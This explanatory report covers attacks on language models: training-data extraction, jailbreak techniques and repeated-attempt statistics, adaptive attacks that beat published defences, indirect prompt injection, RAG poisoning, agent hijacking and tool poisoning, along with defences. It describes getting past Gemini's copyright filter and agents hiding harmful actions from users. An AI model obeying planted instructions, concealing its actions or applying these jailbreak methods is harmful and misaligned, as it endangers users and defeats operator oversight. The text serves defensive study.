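A model can also reproduce a sentence because the sentence is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data. For passages written after its training, which it could not have memorised, the rate was about 1.84%. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

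The researchers also tested how much of certain books Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. For each book, they took a newer one by the same author and found the highest probability the model gave to any of its 50-token passages, excluding quotations from older works. They counted a passage of the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than that. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

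An attacker could not realistically extract most of those memorised passages. Repeated attempts help only if p, the chance of producing the passage on each attempt, isn't too small. With p = 10⁻²¹, about the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, a 95% chance of seeing the passage takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if an attacker could obtain it within a realistic number of queries. For a 95% chance within 100,000 queries, p must be at least about 1 in 33,000, and the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3%.

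### How access and prior knowledge change the result

Output scores let someone who already has a passage calculate p from a single run of the model, even when p is 10⁻²¹. An author can use this to check whether a model memorised their book. Someone who sees only the generated text has to keep generating outputs until the passage appears. Control over how the software picks tokens also helps. Researchers who ran Llama 3.1 70B on their own machine reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book by having the software keep several likely continuations at each step. The commercial interfaces that Ahmed and colleagues used don't offer that option.

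A training passage is usually easier to extract if the attacker knows how it begins. Nasr and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-Neo 6B, using a test set of 16,647 sequences. Prompting the model with each sequence's true opening recovered 5,010 of them. Prompting it with random snippets and generating several hundred billion tokens recovered only 2,417, including 618 that the first attack had missed.

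Knowing how a passage begins may not help an attacker extract the rest from a chat model. The same team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with everything except the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model without chat training completed 75%. A developer who tested ChatGPT only this way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

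Larger models generally memorise more. A billion tokens of output from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA contained about 628,000 different memorised sequences, compared with 2.9 million from the 65-billion-parameter version. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) lists repetition in the training data and prompt length as the other main factors in earlier research. Language may also matter, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to memorise more in languages with little training data than in similar languages with plenty.

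### Deduplication and output filters

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers often remove duplicate documents before training. The Pythia developers released versions of their models trained with and without this step, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they recovered 1.28 million sequences without deduplication and 1.31 million with it. Nasr and colleagues attribute this result to the coarse deduplication method, which left many repeated passages in place. It's hard to do better because removing extra copies of a popular novel, for example, still leaves all the reviews, fan sites and essays that quote it.

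An output filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks close matches. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which began to return empty replies with a link to Google's rules on reciting copyrighted material. They got past it by changing their settings and the wording of their request. A stricter filter would also block legitimate uses. For example, if the retailer's returns page had been in the training data, the filter could stop the assistant from quoting it.

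A filter can even help an attacker with membership inference. If it blocks only text from the training set, an attacker can test whether a ticket they already have was in that set by asking the assistant to repeat it and seeing whether the answer is blocked. A filter also doesn't stop someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. During training, the software caps the change that each example can make to the weights and adds random noise. Let M be this training procedure, D a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

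P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

With ε = 1 and δ ignored, the factor is about 2.7. If a membership test wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data, it can correctly identify at most 2.7% of training records. The same factor limits extraction. If an attacker would have guessed the locker code with probability 1 in 10,000 without the ticket in the data, training on the ticket can raise that to at most 2.7 in 10,000. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the guarantee rules out little, although real attacks may succeed far less often than it allows.

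The limit applies to anything an attacker can work out from the finished model, whether they send ten queries, send ten million or download the weights. Unlike a query limit, it doesn't depend on catching people who open extra accounts. The cap and the noise also make the model less accurate, because they slow down how it learns useful but rare information.

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a customer's address appears in ten tickets, ε for the address is ten times as large, which raises the factor from 2.7 to about 22,000. Deduplication therefore helps, and the retailer could also treat all of a customer's tickets as one record. Facts that hundreds of customers mention, such as an unadvertised habit of granting late refunds, remain easy to learn from the model.

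Differential privacy doesn't protect the model itself. The inequality compares the results of training with and without one record, so it doesn't limit how much a model's answers reveal about its weights or skills. A rival could still recover the last layer of a differentially private assistant or train a copy on its replies. But the copy would reveal no more about any one ticket than the guarantee allows for the original.

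## Query access: direct prompting attacks and the number of attempts

A customer can also use the chat box to make the assistant do things that the retailer or its supplier tried to prevent. This is called a direct prompting attack, and it requires only words. A customer whose first wording fails can try another. Their success depends heavily on how many attempts they can make.

### What a user can do with prompts alone

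The supplier trained the assistant's model to refuse dangerous requests, and the retailer's system prompt adds more rules. A jailbreak gets around restrictions like these. For example, a customer might get the retailer's kettle support assistant to explain how to make a poison.

Users can also make a model reveal its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. An output filter could miss a reply that translated the prompt into French, because the reply would share few words with the original. The retailer would lose little if a customer read its thirty-day rule, but leaking a prompt that contained a password would be serious. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that users can recover the prompt and to keep secrets out of it. Similar requests can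 extract documents that the software retrieved for the model to summarise.

If the model can use tools, a customer can try to get it to misuse them, for example by asking for a refund on an old order. The retailer can prevent this particular misuse with ordinary code in the refund function that checks the order date and rejects late requests, however the customer phrases them.

A user can also waste computing time with prompts that lead to very long answers or repeated tool calls. This slows the service for other customers and costs the retailer money if the supplier charges by the token. If an ordinary conversation costs one cent and an attacker can make one cost a dollar, a thousand such conversations would add $1,000 to the bill. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this a denial-of-wallet attack. A cap on reply length and tool calls limits the loss but also cuts off some long, legitimate requests.

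### How attackers find wording that works

Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that people exploit when they write jailbreaks by hand. The first is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for instance through role-play. The second is that models can process more kinds of text than their safety training covered, so a model may answer a request in a rare language or a simple code that it would refuse in plain English.

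Search programs automate the work by changing part of a prompt, scoring the model's response and keeping the changes that help. A program with access to the weights can calculate which changes look promising, and the resulting prompts sometimes work on other models. One well-known search method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token ending for a prompt, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

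Other attacks use a language model to write prompts. A second model judges the target's reply, and the first uses that judgement to write a better prompt. These attacks need only query access. Some spread the request over a conversation that begins with harmless questions.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on two recent models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fixed disguises now rarely worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised their prompts based on the model's answers.

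### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. A defence that cuts p from 1% to 0.1% makes a single attempt ten times less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100 still has about a 63% chance of success.

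Real results differ from this formula's predictions. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests. The table compares the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding environments with the rate the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
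| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some targets are harder than others. Imagine a test in which half of the harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average p is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on about 43% of them instead of 63%, and no budget will take that above 50%. The calculation has to treat each request b separately, with its own probability p_b, and then take the average:

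success rate = average over b of [1 − (1 − p_b)^k]

Averaging the probabilities first, as the simple formula does, never gives a lower figure and usually gives a higher one.

This also means that a single-attempt test can rank two defences wrongly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for an open model, Gemma 2 9B, on 100 harmful requests with 100 attempts at each. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on 12 requests. The other stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once on only 10 requests. If all the requests had been equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once on about 99 of them against the second defence. Its failures were concentrated on those 10 requests, where an average of about 44 in 100 attempts must have succeeded.

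In the defence with the better single-attempt score, the model judges a request as part of answering it. That judgement is partly random, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable one. The other defence is a separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate screening that always gives the same verdict on the same text, though they didn't measure how much it would slow the system down or how many honest requests it would block.

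Attempts also depend on each other if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because sending that prompt a hundred times then amounts to one attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their early results and repeated the experiment with more randomness in the model's answers.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than one who makes each attempt independently. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested software that chooses from a collection of known jailbreaks. When only the ten weakest jailbreaks were left, methods that used the results of earlier attempts succeeded about 50% of the time across 15 models, compared with about 20% for a method that ignored those results.

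### Ten thousand attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often an attacker can succeed through repeated attempts alone. They randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests, sending up to 10,000 versions of each until the model gave a harmful answer. Their success rate is the share of requests for which at least one version worked, and they checked the apparent successes by hand.

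Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions and 78% with 10,000. If p had been the same for every request, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rise was much slower, and Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law, where N is the number of attempts:

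−log(success rate) = a N^(−b)

A curve through the two Claude results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left-hand side, which gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts. Across models and types of input, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

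Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard, and this alone produces a curve that looks like a power law over a limited range. In Biroli's account, the exponent rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. A forecast from a small number of attempts would then underestimate the results of a large number, which fits the errors that Hughes and colleagues saw. Biroli tested this account on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using data from up to 100 variations of each prompt to predict results at 10,000. Most of these tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user with only a chat box can't do.

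When Hughes and colleagues reused a prompt that had succeeded in this attack, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. An attacker who wants help with a long project therefore has to keep making attempts, although one success is enough for someone who wants a single answer.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

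Two of the 12 defenses are designed to stop jailbreaks. One adds a protective text to the prompt, and the adapted attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. The other, called circuit breakers, trains the model on examples of attacks, and the adapted attack succeeded on all the requests. Hughes and colleagues' random changes had worked on 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts against a model trained with circuit breakers. The difference suggests learning from the model's replies helps an attacker more than thousands of blind attempts. But the tests were not identical, and Nasr and colleagues' attack also used the probability the model gave to a harmful answer, which a chat box doesn't show.

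The other ten defences target prompt injection, mostly indirect. The table shows results for seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The fixed attack is a standard text, while the adaptive attack is a search program that can make up to 800 queries per scenario. The median is calculated only from scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries | Normal tasks completed |
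|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

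PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the system completed only about half as many normal tasks with it. Fixed tests were most clearly misleading for a different model, GPT-5 Mini, on which the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, at most 2.4% of submissions worked on any model. But with hundreds of people trying, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them.

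These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The search program had access to the detector's confidence scores, which a real service would probably hide. Nasr and colleagues also gave attackers large resources to find out whether each defence could be beaten at all, rather than to measure the resources needed.

### Results for 2026 models

Some AI companies now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. How secure a model appears therefore depends on the task and the number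 of attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against the use of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied and also in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. A universal jailbreak reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs for later requests, since the attacker can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

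In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone doesn't show how well a model resists a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time, but repeated attempts would gain nothing if the same 8.5% of requests succeeded every time. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. The new attacks are more informative because developers can train a model against the old ones.

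### What each attempt costs the attacker

Defenders reply that real attackers don't get unlimited attempts. A company can screen each request, review conversations afterwards and close suspicious accounts. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and rapid response to new ones. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk.

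A simple model shows how much account closures could help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability d. The chance of a success before the account closes is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed (d), an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before it is closed. If the account were never closed, the attacker would eventually succeed. An attacker who can open new accounts would need about six on average. If the provider caught half of all failed attempts, the attacker would need about 50. That would deter a casual attacker, but the distillation campaigns of 2026 used thousands of accounts.

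The published evidence for this reply is strongest for classifiers and other filters. At 200 attempts, safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, which still leaves the attacker with better than even odds. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that several layers of defence together cut attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%. Even at 15%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 80% of the time, so layered defences also need some limit on attempts.

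The evidence for bans and monitoring is mostly indirect. Their effect depends on d and on the price of a new account, and outsiders cannot reliably measure either. It also depends on how quickly the provider responds. The adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 to 46 queries, so a review the next day would come too late to stop an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. It could still interrupt a long project, which gives the provider far more conversations to examine.

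Success rates measured with unlimited queries therefore overstate the risk most where attempts are expensive and where the attacker needs many successes. The retailer could open the chat box only to people with a recent order, and a banned customer would then have to buy another kettle under a new name to try again. A free public chatbot has no such barrier. An attacker who first refines a prompt on an open model may also need only a few attempts on the target.

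## Resource control: instructions hidden in what a system reads

An attacker without direct access to a model can still put instructions into its input by writing a product review, email or web page that the system later reads while answering someone else's question. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect attacks to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro and a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. The 2023 paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, applied indirect injection to real products built on language models.

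A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing the request, but when instructions are hidden in a document, the user is the victim. If the model refuses whenever a document looks suspicious, an honest user's task fails and the attacker has still disrupted the service. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a defended agent to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document to finish the user's task.

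### Reading, following and permission

Planted text causes harm only if the system reads it, the model follows it, and the surrounding software permits the resulting action. For a single conversation,

P(harm) = P(read) × P(follow, if read) × P(permit, if followed)

Suppose the retailer lets its support assistant read product reviews. Someone who bought a kettle posts a review containing an instruction to refund their order, without ever speaking to the assistant. When other customers ask about the kettle, the software retrieves this review in 20% of conversations. When the review is retrieved, the model follows the instruction 5% of the time. An employee quickly checks each refund request and approves half of these. The chance of a wrongful refund in one conversation about the kettle is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

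Even with a chance this small, the attacker only has to wait. If a thousand customers ask about the kettle and their conversations are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful refund is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The table shows how different defences change this probability.

| Change to the system | Read | Follow | Permit | One conversation | 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
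| None | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Search returns fewer reviews | 2% | 5% | 50% | 0.05% | 39% |
| Model trained to resist | 20% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% | 39% |
| Employee checks refunds carefully | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% | 39% |
| All three | 2% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| Code refunds only the current customer's orders | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tenfold improvement in any one factor has the same effect, and improvements in different factors multiply. The check in the last row stops this attack however persuasive the review is, because the refund function rejects an order that belongs to someone else. The check also stops a customer from returning a gift that a relative paid for.

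If a filter instead screens each review once, before the assistant can read it, and catches 90% of planted reviews, the attacker's chance of success over a thousand conversations drops to about 10%. A review that passes the filter will almost certainly work eventually. Submitting ten differently worded reviews would raise the attacker's chance to about 65%, if the filter judged each one independently.

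Most experiments measure only part of this product. Researchers usually put the planted text directly into the model's input and give the agent working tools, so P(read) is 1 and little prevents the action. Their success rates are mainly estimates of how often the model follows the text.

### False documents in a retrieval collection

Experiments on RAG also measure whether the system reads the planted text. A RAG system converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and uses them to score how similar each text is to the question. It then passes the few highest-scoring texts to the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. They derived two conditions for the planted text: it must score high enough to reach the model (the retrieval condition), and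 it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would score very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer as fact. In the simplest version, the first part is the question itself. An attacker can write this version without seeing the collection or querying the model or the search component.

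The researchers chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts before answering. The attack success rate here is the share of those questions to which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Texts in the collection | Planted per question | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
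|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 5 | 91% | 92% |

The success rate was still between 94% and 100% with a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Legitimate documents don't weaken the attack, because the search component keeps only five documents.

Tests with incomplete texts show that both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only the question in the smallest collection, the system retrieved every copy, but the attack succeeded on only 3% of questions. When they planted only the false passage, the system retrieved 48% of the planted texts and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. When they planted both parts together, the system retrieved 96% of the texts and the attack succeeded on 97% of questions.

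The setup favors the attacker because five planted texts can fill all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the system retrieves more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The original results are consistent with this, since the success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five texts because the extra ones were not planted. A company could defend itself by retrieving more texts per question, though the attacker could respond by planting more.

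Other defences helped only a little or not at all. Rewording each question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Looking for badly written text didn't work, because GPT-4 had written the false passages fluently, and removing exact duplicates made no difference. The models tested are now old, and a current one might detect conflicts between documents more often. But if all five retrieved texts give the same false answer, the model has little basis for rejecting it.

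The planted passages contain claims and no instructions, so training a model to ignore orders in documents wouldn't stop this attack.

### Agents that act on what they read

Besides answering wrongly, an agent that reads planted text could send a private file to a stranger or run a malicious program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks from ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent worked on a user's task, such as sorting emails or paying a bill, and encountered an instruction to do something else. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

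Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a sample of the office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments that they weren't designed for. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system that will read the text.

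CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When the testers tried each one 25 times, the average rose to 80%. An attacker with resource control can repeat an attack with no extra effort, because each time someone's agent opens a planted page is another attempt.

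#### A public competition

A larger body of evidence comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. CAISI helped analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people attempted more than 250,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

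Dziemian and colleagues report that 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, which is the relevant rate for a company concerned about the action itself, and hid it in roughly half of those.

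The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often on agents that call tools (4.8% of the time) than on agents that operate a computer screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A third party with no access to the target could therefore develop an attack on a resistant model they can query, then plant it where the target will read it. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small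 changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the conversation before the planted text, they knew which action to aim for, and they could watch the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The competition didn't test attacks that unfold over several turns, which could succeed more often.

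The models are also from 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

### Planted text and confirmed harm

Finding a planted instruction outside the laboratory does not show that a product would act on it, and even if it would, that does not prove that anyone lost money or data.

Damianakis and Psounis list EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed. This 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents, allowed zero-click data theft, in which the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. They also list a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code. A working exploit shows that a product people use can read an attacker's instructions, follow them and have the permissions to carry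 them out, but it doesn't show that criminals used the flaw before it was repaired.

Other evidence shows how much planted text is in circulation, but not how many victims it has had. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

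In July 2026, the security vendor Zscaler described two campaigns on live websites. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), the attackers first manipulated search rankings, which made agents more likely to read their pages. They hid instructions where people wouldn't see them, such as off the screen. One site imitated the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the genuine site.

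Zscaler ran its own agent against both sites using 26 models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no genuine site for comparison. These results come from Zscaler's own sandbox, and Mascellino's article mentions no confirmed victims.

Attackers can also plant text in tool listings. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server offers tools and describes them to the model in words. Hiding instructions in such a description is called tool poisoning. Agents can also install skills, which are packages of written instructions for particular jobs. Ox Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026.

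Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, compared with 16% that ran code during installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and zero. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these components. The percentages cover only components that Ox flagged, so they don't show how common malicious tools are overall. The article reports no confirmed theft, and both vendors sell products that protect against such threats.

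### Comparing the defences

A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists several measures that organisations have begun to use against such risks. One is least privilege, the long-standing rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Another is an instruction hierarchy, like the ranking of message sources that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow.

He and colleagues compared a new training method with detectors and with a system design on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table gives the average over five fixed attacks. Here the attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The last two columns show how often the agent finished the user's task.

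| Defence | Type | Attack success | User's task done, under attack | User's task done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | Second run of the model | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | System design | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

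PIPETTE has the best result in every column, but its developers ran the comparison themselves and used fixed attacks, which are an easy test. They tested only one of the three types of defence, trained resistance, against adaptive attacks.

#### Training a model to resist

Developers can collect successful injections and train the model to ignore them. A study by He and colleagues found that a larger collection doesn't always protect the model better. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection. The strongest of three new attacks hijacked the PISmith copy on 19 of 40 test tasks and the RL-Hammer copy on 11.

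PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, probably because both programs repeat a few tricks in new words. Different ways of telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, for example, are all one trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* cautions that the test is small and hard, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the undefended model.

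PIPETTE rewards its attack program for finding new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the software builds a collection of recurring techniques from these descriptions. Each new attack then earns

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The explained score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how fully known techniques account for the attack. An attack that works through a known technique scores close to zero under this formula, even if its wording is entirely new.

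The second half of the method trains the agent. Before each action, it checks whether the last document contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. Training also scores each token by comparing two cases, one in which the developers tell the model to ignore the planted text and one in which they tell it to obey:

token score = log [P(token, told to ignore) / P(token, told to obey)]

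Suppose a token that starts a payment to the attacker has a probability of 1% in the first case and 50% in the second. Its score is log(0.01/0.50), or about −3.9, so training makes the token less likely. With a single pass-or-fail mark for the whole task, the developers couldn't tell an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up. Adding the token scores raised the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 60.8% to 65.0%.

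The researchers also ran search programs that rewrote attacks up to about 250 times per task. The more successful program hijacked an undefended 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 70% of the 40 tasks. SecOPD, an earlier training method, reduced this to 30%, and PIPETTE reduced it to 5%. The same program hijacked gpt-oss-20b on 92.5% of tasks, despite that model's instruction hierarchy, and PIPETTE reduced this to 10%.

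PIPETTE made the larger Qwen model slightly less likely to complete users' tasks. During those attacks, the model completed 90% of tasks with PIPETTE and 97.5% without it. With no attack, the figures were 92.8% and 93.8%. The search programs used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more resources might do better. Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but it can't guarantee that the model never will.

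#### Detecting planted text

A detector examines each document before the model reads it, which lowers P(read) in the three-factor calculation. It can also discard content the user needs. Under an attack that imitates the model's chat format, PromptGuard held the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks because the detector discards everything in a flagged document. Someone who wants the retailer's assistant to stop using a review page could do so by adding a suspicious sentence to the page.

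The detectors' effect on ordinary tasks depends on the model. When there was no attack, the two detectors in the table did not reduce the share of tasks Qwen3-4B completed, but they cut Llama-3.1-8B's share from 40% to 32% with one and 35% with the other.

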